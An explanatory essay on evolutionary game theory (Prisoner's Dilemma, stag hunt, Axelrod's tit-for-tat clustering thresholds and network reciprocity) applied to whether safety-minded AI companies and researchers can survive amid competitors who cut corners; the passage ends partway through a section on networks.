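# Can a safety-minded minority survive among defectors? Clustering, cooperation and where safety researchers work

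## What game are cooperators and defectors playing?

Evolutionary game theory is the mathematical study of how behaviours spread or disappear in a population when the success of each behaviour depends on what everyone else does. Biologists developed it in the 1970s to explain animal conflict, and social scientists now also apply it to habits that people copy from one another. In its models, a cooperator gives something up so that others benefit, and a defector takes such benefits without giving anything up. Neither term is a moral judgment. One of the field's central problems is explaining why cooperation is common among animals and people when defectors ought to do better, since they avoid the sacrifice.

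The development of advanced AI raises the same problem. Suppose three of twenty AI companies delay each new model by three months to test it for dangerous abilities, and the other seventeen do not. The three companies lose customers because of the delay, while the lower chance of a disaster benefits all twenty and the public. If investors and staff then move to the faster companies, the careful three will shrink or give up the tests.

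Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that competition could lead AI companies to underinvest in safety in this way. Many people in the industry now agree. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models of their time, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. Whether the careful minority must lose depends on the payoffs and on how payoffs lead to growth or decline.

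### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the donation game

The standard model is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation tried out on two colleagues in 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker added the story of two arrested accomplices held in separate cells. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both confess than if both stay silent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) labels the payoffs R for reward, S for sucker, T for temptation and P for punishment. The table shows what the actor in each row receives.

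| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Actor cooperates** | R | S |
| **Actor defects** | T | P |

The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when T > R > P > S. Defecting earns T instead of R against a cooperator, and P instead of S against a defector. Defection is therefore the better move in either case, and two players who both reason this way end up with P, although both would have preferred R. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, names two motives for defecting. Greed is T − R, the gain from exploiting a cooperator, and fear is P − S, the loss a player avoids by not being the only one to cooperate.

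Most of the mathematics of cooperation uses a simpler version, the donation game. Each player can give up an amount c so that the other player gains a larger amount b. With b = 3 and c = 1, the payoffs are:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Actor cooperates** | b − c = 2 | −c = −1 |
| **Actor defects** | b = 3 | 0 |

Here greed and fear both equal c, because a player saves exactly the cost of cooperating by defecting, whatever the other player does. The ratio b/c, here 3, is the benefit of a cooperative act per unit of cost.

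### From payoffs to change over time

Classical game theory studies what a rational player would choose. Evolutionary game theory doesn't require rational players, only some process that makes behaviours with higher payoffs more common. In biology that process is reproduction. Animals that do well leave more offspring, which inherit their behaviour. Nowak (2006) notes in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* that reproduction can also be cultural. People imitate those who do well. In a market, companies that earn more can expand while others go bankrupt, so the mix of behaviours changes even if no company changes its own.

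Hauert's *Mathematical Models of Cooperation* describes a simple imitation rule. A randomly chosen individual compares its payoff with that of one of its neighbours. It copies the neighbour's behaviour only if the neighbour's payoff is higher, with a probability proportional to the difference. Repeated many times in a large population where everyone has many neighbours, this rule gives the same result as the replicator equation, the basic equation of the field. In that equation, a behaviour's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population's average.

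Now apply it to the donation game in a well-mixed population, one in which everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Let x be the share of cooperators. Everyone, cooperator or defector, meets a cooperator with probability x and so receives xb on average. Defectors keep all of it, and cooperators end up with xb − c. The replicator equation then becomes

dx/dt = −c · x · (1 − x)

which is negative whenever the population contains both types. With b = 3, c = 1 and a population that starts out 90% cooperative, the decline runs like this:

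| Time | Share of cooperators | Cooperator's payoff | Defector's payoff | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 1.70 | 2.70 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 55% | 0.65 | 1.65 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 14% | −0.58 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 2% | −0.93 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

Defectors always earn exactly 1 more than cooperators, but this advantage drives down everyone's earnings, including their own. At time 6 a defector earns 0.07, far less than the 1.70 a cooperator earned at the start. If everyone had cooperated throughout, each would have earned 2.

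The equation for the decline includes the cost of cooperating but not the benefit b. Doubling the good that each cooperative act does would not slow the cooperators' disappearance, because in a well-mixed population defectors receive as much of that good as cooperators do. The uncomfortable implication for AI safety is that a safety measure can be enormously valuable to the world and still do nothing to keep the company that pays for it in business.

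Cooperators are at a slightly greater disadvantage in small populations because they cannot receive their own help. By Nowak's formulas, this widens the defectors' lead from c to c + b/(N − 1), where N is the number of individuals. Among five companies with b = 3 and c = 1, the lead is 1.75.

### Surviving, spreading and doing good

Whether cooperators succeed can depend on what success means. One meaning is surviving as a minority, with their share settling above zero without taking over. Hauert's example is the snowdrift game, in which two drivers are stuck on either side of a snowdrift. Both get home if either one shovels, and they split the work if both do. Against someone who will not shovel, shovelling alone still beats staying stuck, so the cooperators' share grows when they are rare and shrinks when they are common. It settles at 1 − c/(2b − c), where b is the benefit of getting home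 and c is the cost of shovelling. With b = 6 and c = 5, that is about 29%.

Spreading is harder. A behaviour spreads if its share of the population rises from a low starting point, which biologists call invasion. It reaches fixation if it takes over the whole population. Cooperators in the donation game above neither spread nor reach fixation.

Cooperators still do good while their share shrinks. At time 4 in the table, they are down to 14% and falling, but the average payoff is still 0.28 instead of zero. This matters if the danger is greatest during a limited period. A safety-minded company, one that gives up some speed, money or influence to lower the risk from AI, might prevent a disaster in a critical year and go bankrupt the year after. Conversely, a company might prosper after it stops making these sacrifices, but its survival would not preserve the cooperative behaviour. A safety-minded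 company's growth can also do some harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, concedes that a leading company has more power to pull others towards safe practices, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

### Researchers and companies as players

The players could be researchers within a company. A safety-minded researcher might spend a month looking for signs of deception in an AI model while colleagues raise its test scores. The cost to the researcher is the promotion or influence that those colleagues win instead. The benefit goes to the employer, whose product is safer, and to people outside the company. Imitation happens when new staff copy the habits of those who got ahead, and managers add to the effect when they choose whom to hire and promote. If safety work earns the same pay and promotions as other work, the researcher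 bears little cost and is hardly a cooperator in the game's sense, however useful the work is.

The players could also be competing companies. Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, which would be the cost. The benefit is lower risk for everyone, plus any published safety techniques that rivals can adopt. On imitation, Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. "Almost without fail", he writes, other companies then took more interest in that practice. This is one executive's account of his own company's success, without figures. Such a practice is also only partly cooperative, because the good recruits it attracts offset some of its cost and give rivals a selfish reason to copy it.

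What is true of a company may not be true of the people who work there. A careful company can employ people who give up nothing, and safety-minded researchers can give up a great deal while working at a company that races.

The donation game also needs one adjustment, because lower risk from AI benefits many parties at once, including the one that pays for it. The public goods game, another standard model in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, allows for this. Each of n players can put money into a common pot, which is multiplied by m and shared equally among all n. Suppose five companies play and m is 3. A company that pays in 1 gets back 0.6 and so loses 0.4, while each of the other four gains 0.6. If all five pay in 1, each ends up 2 ahead. The dilemma disappears once m exceeds n, because each contributor then gets back more than it put in, whatever the others do. A company with a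 large enough stake in avoiding disaster would pay for safety even if nobody else did.

### When safety pays if enough others choose it

There is another way out of the Prisoner's Dilemma. If R is larger than T, a player who expects the other to cooperate does best by cooperating too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, and either can catch a hare alone. The encyclopedia gives these payoffs:

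| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Actor hunts stag** | 4 | 0 |
| **Actor hunts hare** | 3 | 3 |

In the Stag Hunt, players have no greedy reason to defect against a cooperator, but they still have reason to fear cooperating alone. Hunting stag together and hunting hare apart are both stable, so this is a coordination game, and the difficulty is getting everyone to the better of the two outcomes. In a well-mixed population where a fraction x hunts stag, stag hunters earn 4x on average and hare hunters earn 3, so cooperation spreads if more than three quarters already cooperate and dies out if fewer do. A small minority of cooperators shrinks, as it does in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in the Stag Hunt a large enough majority can sustain itself.

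Which of the two games describes AI development depends mainly on how bad the players think a disaster would be. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, worked out the boundary for two countries racing to build AI that could replace human thought in most economic and military tasks. Write A for the payoff from getting there first and B for the payoff from coming second. A cautious country has a chance q, below one half, of beating a rival that cuts corners. If either country cuts corners, both bear an expected cost K from the added danger. The race is a Prisoner's Dilemma when

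(0.5 − q) × (A − B) > K

and a coordination game when K is the larger side. The left-hand side is what a country gains by racing against a cautious rival. With A = 10, B = 2 and q = 0.3, it comes to 1.6. If the shared cost is 1, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. If the cost is 2.5, two cautious countries have no reason to break ranks. But a country that thinks its rival equally likely to race or hold back would still do better to race, and with these numbers that remains true until the cost passes 3.2. Removing the temptation does not by itself create enough trust.

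A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing building superintelligent AI with not building it. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race becomes a stag hunt once the chance of catastrophe passes 10%. If catastrophe is only as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%. According to the post, Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance at 10% or more. But the ratio of nine is a judgement that nobody can measure, and rivals may judge it differently. This is a serious problem because a player with Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs will defect whatever the other does, and the other player, knowing this, does better to defect too.

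Public statements do little to settle which game the companies are in. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that on September 12, 2026, leading figures at Anthropic, SpaceXAI, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that a refusal would expose the calls for a slowdown as a bid for favourable regulation. But players in both games prefer that everyone slow down and are reluctant to do it alone. The games differ in what a company would do if it were sure that the others had slowed.

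In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, Anthropic says it cannot commit alone to all the precautions it recommends for the industry, since "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It has adopted further commitments that apply when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. A stag hunter would behave this way, though the promise requires little of the company until the condition is met. After Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would follow suit, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Letting evaluators in is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead, so it is weak evidence of whether the companies would match each other on pace.

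S is the lowest payoff in both games, so a company that is cautious alone does badly. Unless the payoffs change, its prospects depend on dealing with the same partners repeatedly or meeting other cooperators more often than it would in a well-mixed population.

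## How small a cluster can survive among defectors?

When a Prisoner's Dilemma is repeated, cooperators can stop helping a partner who does not help them, which they cannot do in a single game. The political scientist Axelrod (1981) showed in *The Emergence of Cooperation among Egoists* that this lets a small cluster of cooperators establish itself even when everyone else always defects, as long as at least a small share of its members' dealings are with one another.

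The cooperators in Axelrod's argument use a conditional strategy called tit for tat. They cooperate in the first round and then copy whatever their partner did in the previous round.

Axelrod's book *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) describes the two computer tournaments that made tit for tat famous. Game theorists entered 14 programs in the first, and entrants from six countries submitted 62 to the second. Tit for tat, which Anatol Rapoport submitted, was the simplest program in the first tournament and won both. Axelrod then simulated further rounds in which each program's share of the population grew with its score. HARRINGTON, the only program in the top fifteen that would defect first, gained ground for about 200 generations, then declined as the programs it exploited disappeared. It was extinct by generation 1,000.

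Tit for tat won the tournaments by scoring well with many different partners. It cannot outscore any single opponent, because it never defects more often than the opponent does. García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, add that its success depended heavily on the other entries, so a different tournament could have ended very differently. The cluster argument follows from the payoffs, so it doesn't depend on the tournament results.

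### The threshold

Axelrod's payoffs are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. The next round has weight w relative to the current one, which can reflect the chance that two players will meet again, a preference for earlier rewards, or both. If w is the chance of meeting again and equals 0.9, a partnership lasts ten rounds on average. The table gives the expected total payoff for the player in each row.

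| | Partner plays tit for tat | Partner always cooperates | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit for tat** | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| **Always cooperates** | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| **Always defects** | 14 | 50 | 10 |

When two tit-for-tat players play ten rounds, each earns 3 per round. Against a defector, a tit-for-tat player earns nothing in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine.

If a few tit-for-tat players join a large population of defectors, and p is the share of their interactions that they have with one another, their average score is 30p + 9(1 − p). The defectors almost never meet a newcomer, so they average 10. The newcomers score higher when 21p is greater than 1, so p must exceed 1/21, or slightly less than 5%.

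The same comparison for any payoffs gives

p > (P − S) / [(R − wP)/(1 − w) − S]

The numerator is how much less a tit-for-tat player scores against a defector than another defector would. The denominator is how much more a tit-for-tat player scores with its own kind than with a defector. With Axelrod's payoffs, the threshold simplifies to 1/(2n + 1), where n is the expected number of rounds.

| w | Expected rounds | Threshold for tit for tat | Threshold for unconditional cooperators |
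|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1/5 | 1/3 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1/21 | 1/3 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1/201 | 1/3 |
| 0.99654 | 289 | 1/579 | 1/3 |

In the last row, half of all partnerships last at least 200 rounds. Axelrod writes that one interaction in a thousand is then enough, but this is slightly too optimistic, because the formula gives nearly two in a thousand.

The threshold is a share of interactions, so it does not depend directly on the number of players in the cluster. Two players who have a tenth of their interactions with each other are above the 1/21 threshold, while a thousand players scattered among millions of defectors are below it if they meet one another only by chance.

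### Why discrimination matters

Unconditional cooperators, who help every partner in every round, need a much larger share. They earn 30 from each other and nothing from defectors, so their average is 30p, which exceeds 10 only when p is above one third.

Both kinds of cooperator earn 20 points more than the defectors' usual score when paired with their own kind, but they lose different amounts to defectors. Against a defector, tit for tat ends up 1 point below the usual score, so one good partnership makes up for twenty bad ones. An unconditional cooperator ends up 10 points below, so one good partnership makes up for only two. Longer partnerships do not help the unconditional cooperator, because its losses grow as fast as its gains.

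Axelrod generalises this in Proposition 6 of the book. The strategies that need the least clustering to invade a population of defectors are the ones he calls maximally discriminating. Such a strategy eventually cooperates even if its partner never has. After that, it never cooperates again with a partner who always defects, but always cooperates with a partner who uses the same strategy. How long the player waits before first cooperating does not affect the threshold, because waiting reduces the possible loss and the possible gain in the same proportion.

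Discrimination also determines whether cooperators can eventually do without a cluster. If everyone meets at random, tit for tat outscores constant defection once it makes up more than 1/17 of the population, about 6%. Unconditional cooperators never outscore defectors. A defector scores 50 against each of them, so defectors do better as these cooperators become more common.

### Why defectors cannot return the same way

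Constant defection is always collectively stable (Axelrod's Proposition 5), which means that a single newcomer with a different strategy can't earn more than the defectors already there. A newcomer who cooperates with partners who always defect loses by it and can't recover the loss in later rounds, so newcomers have to arrive in a cluster.

Clusters of defectors do not have the same advantage against an established population of tit-for-tat players. By Proposition 7, a cluster cannot invade a "nice" strategy, one that never defects first, unless a single newcomer can. Natives who use a nice strategy earn R in every round with one another, and no strategy can earn more than that with its own kind. The cluster's members therefore cannot earn more with one another than natives do. If a single newcomer cannot invade, they cannot earn more than that against natives either, so their average across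 both kinds of game cannot be higher than the natives' score.

The result covers only nice strategies that already resist single invaders. Unconditional cooperation doesn't qualify, because one defector among unconditional cooperators earns 50 while they earn 30. Tit for tat resists single invaders if w is at least as large as both (T − R)/(T − P) and (T − R)/(R − S). With Axelrod's payoffs, w must be at least two thirds. At w = 0.5, tit for tat can enter a population of defectors if a fifth of its interactions are inside the cluster. Once it is common, however, a player who alternates between defecting and cooperating can invade, earning 6.7 against tit for tat players while they earn 6 with each other.

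A low w could also undo cooperation that has lasted for years. Axelrod's example is a manufacturer close to bankruptcy, whose best customers start finding reasons not to pay because they do not expect to need it again. An AI company might likewise stop cooperating with its rivals if it expected to win the race for good, since it would no longer need their cooperation.

### Students, companies and scattered cooperators

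Axelrod's illustration is close to the question of where safety researchers should work. He imagines a business school teacher who trains a class to start by cooperating in the firms they join and to reciprocate cooperation from other firms. The graduates will benefit from the lesson if they do not "disperse too widely". In the example with w = 0.9, a firm that adopts tit for tat can benefit even if only 5% of its interactions are with other such firms.

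The example is hypothetical and moves quickly from graduates to firms, but a new employee rarely decides how a company treats its competitors. The arithmetic would apply to safety researchers only if they had enough influence to decide how their employer behaves, or if the interactions that count were between the researchers themselves.

Even a few cooperating companies can do better than a majority of defectors. Suppose three of twenty companies play tit for tat, the other seventeen always defect, and every company deals equally often with every other. With w = 0.9, a tit-for-tat company averages 11.2 per partnership and a defector 10.6. Two tit-for-tat companies would average 10.1 against the defectors' 10.4, so they would have to deal with each other more often to keep up. Three companies that cooperated unconditionally would average 3.2 against the defectors' 16.3.

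These figures apply only to help that a company can give to one partner and withhold from another, such as an early warning about a security flaw. A company can't withhold the benefit of a three-month delay for safety testing, which lowers the risk for defectors too. Axelrod acknowledges in the book's notes that dilemmas among many players at once work differently. In those dilemmas, the harm from a defection is spread over everyone, defectors may be anonymous, and no player can fully reward or punish another.

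### The rule for a single encounter

Cooperators can also succeed without repetition or memory if they meet one another often enough. Let r measure assortment. Each individual meets its own type with probability r and otherwise meets a random member of the population. If x is the share of cooperators, a cooperator meets another cooperator with probability r + (1 − r)x, and a defector meets one with probability (1 − r)x. In the donation game, the average payoffs are

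cooperator: b[r + (1 − r)x] − c

defector: b(1 − r)x

The cooperator's lead is rb − c, so cooperation gains whenever r > c/b. The share x has dropped out, which means that the rule is the same for a tiny minority and a large majority. The equation for the change in the cooperators' share becomes

dx/dt = (rb − c) · x · (1 − x)

In a well-mixed population, r is zero and the benefit has no effect on the cooperators' decline. With assortment, the benefit matters because more of it reaches other cooperators. With b = 3 and c = 1, r must exceed one third to stop the decline. If b doubles, r only has to exceed one sixth.

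The repeated donation game with b = 3 and c = 1 also gives the same thresholds as Axelrod's payoffs. In both games, mutual cooperation earns 2 more per round than mutual defection, and cooperating with a defector earns 1 less than defecting against one.

The minimum can be higher in a stag hunt. If a shared stag is worth 4 and a hare 3, a few stag hunters need more than three quarters of their encounters to be with one another. Repetition also lowers the minimum here, to 3/13, or about 23%, for hunters who play tit for tat with w = 0.9.

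The biologist W. D. Hamilton derived an inequality of the same form in 1964 while studying help between relatives. *Non-vertical cultural transmission, assortment and the evolution of cooperation* gives Hamilton's rule as c < b × r, the condition for a gene for helping to spread. Here r is relatedness, the probability that a gene taken from the helper and its counterpart in the recipient are copies from a common ancestor. For full siblings r is one half, so the benefit must be more than twice the cost. In 1982, Ilan Eshel and Luca Cavalli-Sforza studied a related model in which individuals tend to meet their own type, which may happen because of shared ancestry or for other reasons.

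Fletcher and Doebeli (2009), in *A simple and general explanation for the evolution of altruism*, use a thought experiment to separate kinship from assortment. Two genes, A and B, each cause a bacterium to release an enzyme that helps other bacteria but reduces its own fitness. An experimenter always pairs a carrier of A with a carrier of B, and pairs the bacteria that have neither gene with one another. Help from A never reaches another carrier of A, yet both genes spread because bacteria that help receive more help than those that do not, whoever provides it.

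The same reasoning covers the public goods game. With five players and a pot that triples each contribution, Fletcher and Doebeli's formula implies that contributors gain ground if the average number of contributors among their four partners exceeds the defectors' average by at least 2/3. In groups formed at random from a large population, the difference is zero, so contributors lose ground.

Tit for tat fits this account too. Fletcher and Doebeli describe it as a strategy that creates assortment, because its users give most of their help to cooperators even if they meet their partners at random. This explains why it needs much less clustering than unconditional cooperation, whose users help everyone they meet and so rely on clustering to meet other cooperators.

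Beliefs can benefit from assortment in the same way. *The evolution of zero-sum and positive-sum worldviews* models people who overestimate how often everyone can gain together. They tend to prosper if they are likely to meet others with the same bias, because people with that bias invest more in shared projects.

### What mistakes do to the threshold

Axelrod's calculation assumes that players never err. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other copies the defection in the next round, the first then copies that, and they keep taking turns defecting until one of them errs again. In a very long partnership with occasional mistakes, their average payoff falls from 3 per round to 2.25.

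Errors do modest damage when partnerships are shorter. With w = 0.9, the threshold rises from 4.8% to about 5.4% if random errors occur in 1% of moves, and to about 8.4% if they occur in 5%. Axelrod also reran the first tournament with a 1% chance that a player would misperceive the partner's last move, and tit for tat won again.

More forgiving strategies recover better from accidental defections. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after earning T or R and changes it after earning P or S. If one of two such players defects by accident, both defect in the next round and cooperate again the round after. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) notes that this strategy outperforms tit for tat when players make occasional mistakes.

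But win-stay, lose-shift is worse than tit for tat at entering a hostile population. Against a constant defector, it cooperates every second round and earns only 4.7 points in Axelrod's example. It therefore needs about 21% of its interactions to be with its own kind, more than four times the share tit for tat needs. Forgiveness helps a large community of cooperators more than a small cluster, which has reason to be strict.

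Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues (2018), in *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity*, found that reciprocity works less well when a player's experience with one partner affects how it treats another, and that sustaining cooperation then takes more forgiveness. Partnerships may also have to last longer than the cluster formula implies. In the simulations in *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints*, which include random matching, cooperation was unlikely to evolve when games lasted fewer than about ten rounds.

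### Why no strategy is safe for good

A more serious objection is that tit for tat can be vulnerable even after it has won. Axelrod counts a newcomer as an invader only if it earns more than the natives. Evolutionary stability is a stricter standard, which also requires the natives to do better than newcomers who earn the same at first. In 1987, Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum proved that no pure strategy (one that never chooses its moves at random) meets this standard in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma when the future matters enough.

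The argument uses combinations of rare strategies. Suppose a few players in a tit-for-tat population defect in the first round and then play tit for tat. A native who meets one of them alternates retaliation with it and earns 23.7 if w is 0.9. A more patient player, who retaliates only after two defections in a row, overlooks the first defection and earns 27. The patient player earns 30 with natives, as they do with one another, so it has an advantage as long as players who defect first keep appearing.

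García and van Veelen describe a simpler route back to defection. Unconditional cooperators behave exactly like tit-for-tat players as long as nobody defects, so they earn the same payoff and can become more common by chance. If they become common enough, defectors can invade, which they could not do in a population of only tit-for-tat players. With Axelrod's payoffs and w = 0.9, both kinds of cooperator earn 30 when nobody defects, and a rare defector earns more than that once unconditional cooperators make up more than four ninths of the population.

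Axelrod anticipated part of this problem in a note, where he suggests that recognising defectors and retaliating against them may take resources, so players might do better by giving up those abilities if nearly everyone is nice. A group of cooperators that has not met a defector for years could lose its defences without visibly changing its behaviour.

García and van Veelen report that for every strategy that is a best response to itself, some harmless-looking variant lets in a strategy that could not have invaded alone. More memory or sophistication does not remove this weakness. As a result, cooperation spreads, collapses and returns in a cycle. How much time a population spends in each phase depends partly on how new strategies arise.

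García and Traulsen simulated a population of twenty in which the only strategies were tit for tat, unconditional cooperation and constant defection. The population spent much of its time drifting between the two cooperative strategies before defectors invaded. They also found that models with only these three strategies overestimate cooperation, since two of the three are cooperative. Adding every other strategy that responds to the partner's last move lowered cooperation modestly. According to *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, cooperative strategies can also take over small populations through random drift.

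### Repetition and assortment together

In Axelrod's account, cooperators need clustering only until they make up a few per cent of the population. But if cooperation keeps collapsing in these cycles, they need it again after every collapse.

In *Direct reciprocity in structured populations*, van Veelen, García and colleagues (2012) tested how repetition and assortment work together. Their simulations allowed any strategy that can be carried out by a finite state automaton, a simple machine that moves between a limited number of internal states in response to its partner's actions. This set is far larger than the ones modellers usually pick by hand. With repetition alone, the population moved endlessly between cooperation and defection, and defection was substantially more frequent. Adding a small amount of assortment raised cooperation to high levels, sustained by conditional strategies.

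In *Scientists develop new theoretical model on the evolution of cooperation* (2012), a Max Planck Society press release, García summarised the recipe for cooperation as "a bit of structure and a lot of repetition". Assortment could also sustain cooperation with little repetition, but only if it was strong. When assortment was strong enough to make cooperation very likely, too much repetition could reduce cooperation, because reciprocity can protect established defectors as well as cooperators.

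For a safety-minded minority, the 2012 result is a stronger argument for lasting ties than Axelrod's threshold is. A group of conditional cooperators may start to grow if 5% of its dealings are with like-minded partners, but that does not ensure the group will last. Its members do better if they keep meeting one another more often than they would by chance, even after they become common.

All these models take the amount of assortment as given. Assortment may come from a network that limits who meets whom, or from people's freedom to choose their partners. But Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues point out in *Repeated games with partner choice* (2025) that the freedom to leave also makes it harder for partners to discipline each other.

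## Which network structures favour cooperators?

A network can create the assortment that cooperators need. If actors interact only with their neighbours and copy only them, behaviour spreads locally, and cooperators end up beside other cooperators without having to recognise them or seek them out. Most models of this process leave out memory and retaliation. In these models, an actor either cooperates with all its neighbours or defects against all of them, so a cooperator's only protection is its position in the network.

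### Blocks of cooperators on a grid

In 1992, Martin Nowak and Robert May put the Prisoner's Dilemma on a square grid, with one player in each cell. Each player plays its eight neighbours, adds up the payoffs, and then adopts the strategy of the highest scorer among those eight and itself. All players update at the same time and without randomness, so the starting arrangement of strategies determines everything that follows.

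Nowak (2006), in *Spatial Games*, works through a version in which two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector earns T (more than 1) from a cooperator, and all other payoffs are zero or nearly so. A lone cooperator among defectors scores nothing and disappears after one round. A block of nine cooperators, three by three, does much better:

| Player | Cooperators it touches | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator at the centre | 8 | 8 |
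| Cooperator in the middle of a side | 5 | 5 |
| Cooperator at a corner | 3 | 3 |
| Defector facing the middle of a side | 3 | 3T |

If T is below 5/3, the defector in the last row earns less than the cooperator it faces, so it switches and the block grows. Below 3/2, the block also grows at its corners. Between 5/3 and 8/3, the block stays the same size. The defectors outside earn more than the border cooperators, but every border cooperator also touches the centre player, whose 8 points beat any defector's score. Above 8/3, the block disappears. A block of only four cooperators has no centre player, and it disappears once T exceeds 3/2.

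A lone defector among cooperators scores 8T and converts all eight neighbours, but the new defectors then earn almost nothing from one another. Below T = 8/5, only clusters of cooperators can keep growing, and above 5/3 only clusters of defectors can. Between these values, both can grow, and the population settles at about 30% cooperators in clusters that constantly collide, break up and form again. According to EvoLudo, Hauert's online collection of simulations, clusters of cooperators can expand along straight borders but are vulnerable at corners and along ragged edges.

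These payoffs are favourable to cooperators because someone who cooperates with a defector earns practically the same as someone who defects against one, whereas in the donation game the cooperator would earn c less.

A more damaging criticism came from Huberman and Glance (1993), who pointed out in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* that people and organisms rarely act in unison. They reran the model on a grid of 99 by 99 cells, starting with one defector in the middle. When all players updated their strategies at the same time, they got Nowak and May's intricate mixture of cooperators and defectors, but when players updated one at a time, everyone was defecting within about a hundred generations.

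In that run, the temptation to defect was high enough for a single defector to spread even when players switched simultaneously, so the run does not show that cooperators always lose when players take turns. Later simulations in which players switched one at a time, and partly at random, again produced lasting mixtures of cooperators and defectors. Huberman and Glance also found that the more out of date the scores players acted on, the more cooperation survived. Companies change their practices at different times but often on old information about their rivals, so neither simultaneous switching nor turn-taking is obviously more realistic.

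### More benefit than neighbours

The grid results depend on one layout and on players who always copy the best scorer. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs and social networks*, looked for a condition that would hold on many networks. In their model, a cooperator pays c for each of its k neighbours, and each neighbour receives b. They found that selection favours cooperation if

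b/c > k

With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperators have an advantage on a ring, where everyone has two neighbours, but not on a grid where everyone has four.

The rule holds under three assumptions. Selection is weak (the game has only a small effect on an actor's overall success). The network is regular (everyone has the same number of neighbours) and much larger than k. Behaviour changes by death-birth updating, in which a randomly chosen actor dies and its neighbours compete to fill the empty place, with better chances for those who earn more. In a social setting, this represents an actor reconsidering its behaviour and copying a neighbour.

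Selection favours cooperation if a single cooperator's behaviour has a better chance of eventually taking over the population than it would if the game made no difference. In a population of 100, that baseline is 1%, so a chance of 1.1% would qualify. A lone cooperator on a favourable network may therefore still be almost certain to fail.

To see where the rule comes from, suppose a cooperator and a defector compete for the same empty place. Each has k − 1 other neighbours. Because behaviour spreads from neighbour to neighbour, the cooperator has on average exactly one more cooperator among these neighbours than the defector does. It therefore receives b more than the defector but loses ck by helping all its neighbours, so its payoff is higher if b is greater than ck.

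Ohtsuki and colleagues compare the condition b/c > k with Hamilton's rule, which requires relatedness, r, to exceed c/b. On a network, 1/k takes the place of r, so having fewer neighbours has the same effect as being more closely related. In their simulations of rings, grids and random networks, b/c > k was necessary but not always sufficient, and it fitted less well when the number of neighbours varied. They also proposed testing the prediction by having people play on fixed networks, which experimenters later did.

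The threshold is higher in small populations. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (Allen, Lippner and Nowak, 2019) gives a formula for it, which becomes (N − 2)/(N/k − 2) for a regular network of N actors with k neighbours each. The table compares the thresholds for twenty actors and a thousand.

| Neighbours (k) | Minimum b/c, 20 actors | Minimum b/c, 1,000 actors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.0 |
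| 4 | 6 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 9 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 36 | 8.1 |
| 9 | 81 | 9.1 |
| 10 | never | 10.2 |

When actors are each linked to half the population or more, no benefit from cooperation is large enough to favour cooperators. An industry of twenty companies that all watch and deal with one another is far above that threshold.

The starting positions of the first cooperators can also matter. *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs* (Chen, McAvoy and Nowak, 2016) calculates the threshold for every possible starting arrangement. On many small networks, placing a second cooperator next to the first lowers the threshold, but badly placed additional cooperators can raise it, in some cases so far that no benefit is large enough. On large networks, the threshold is close to k for any arrangement. Arrangement matters much more on Nowak and May's grid, where a lone cooperator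 always disappears but a block may take over. When selection is weak, a lone cooperator's behaviour can spread to a few neighbours by chance, so a cluster can form even if there was none at the start.

### A formula for any network

Real networks are rarely regular, and some ties are stronger than others. *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (Allen, Lippner and colleagues, 2016) gives the exact threshold for any network, again under weak selection and death-birth updating. In this model, each tie has a weight that determines both how often two actors interact and how likely one is to copy the other.

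The formula comes from comparing a cooperator with the actors two steps away from it. When an actor reconsiders its behaviour, its neighbours compete to be copied. A cooperator therefore competes with its neighbours' other neighbours, and it needs to earn more than they do.

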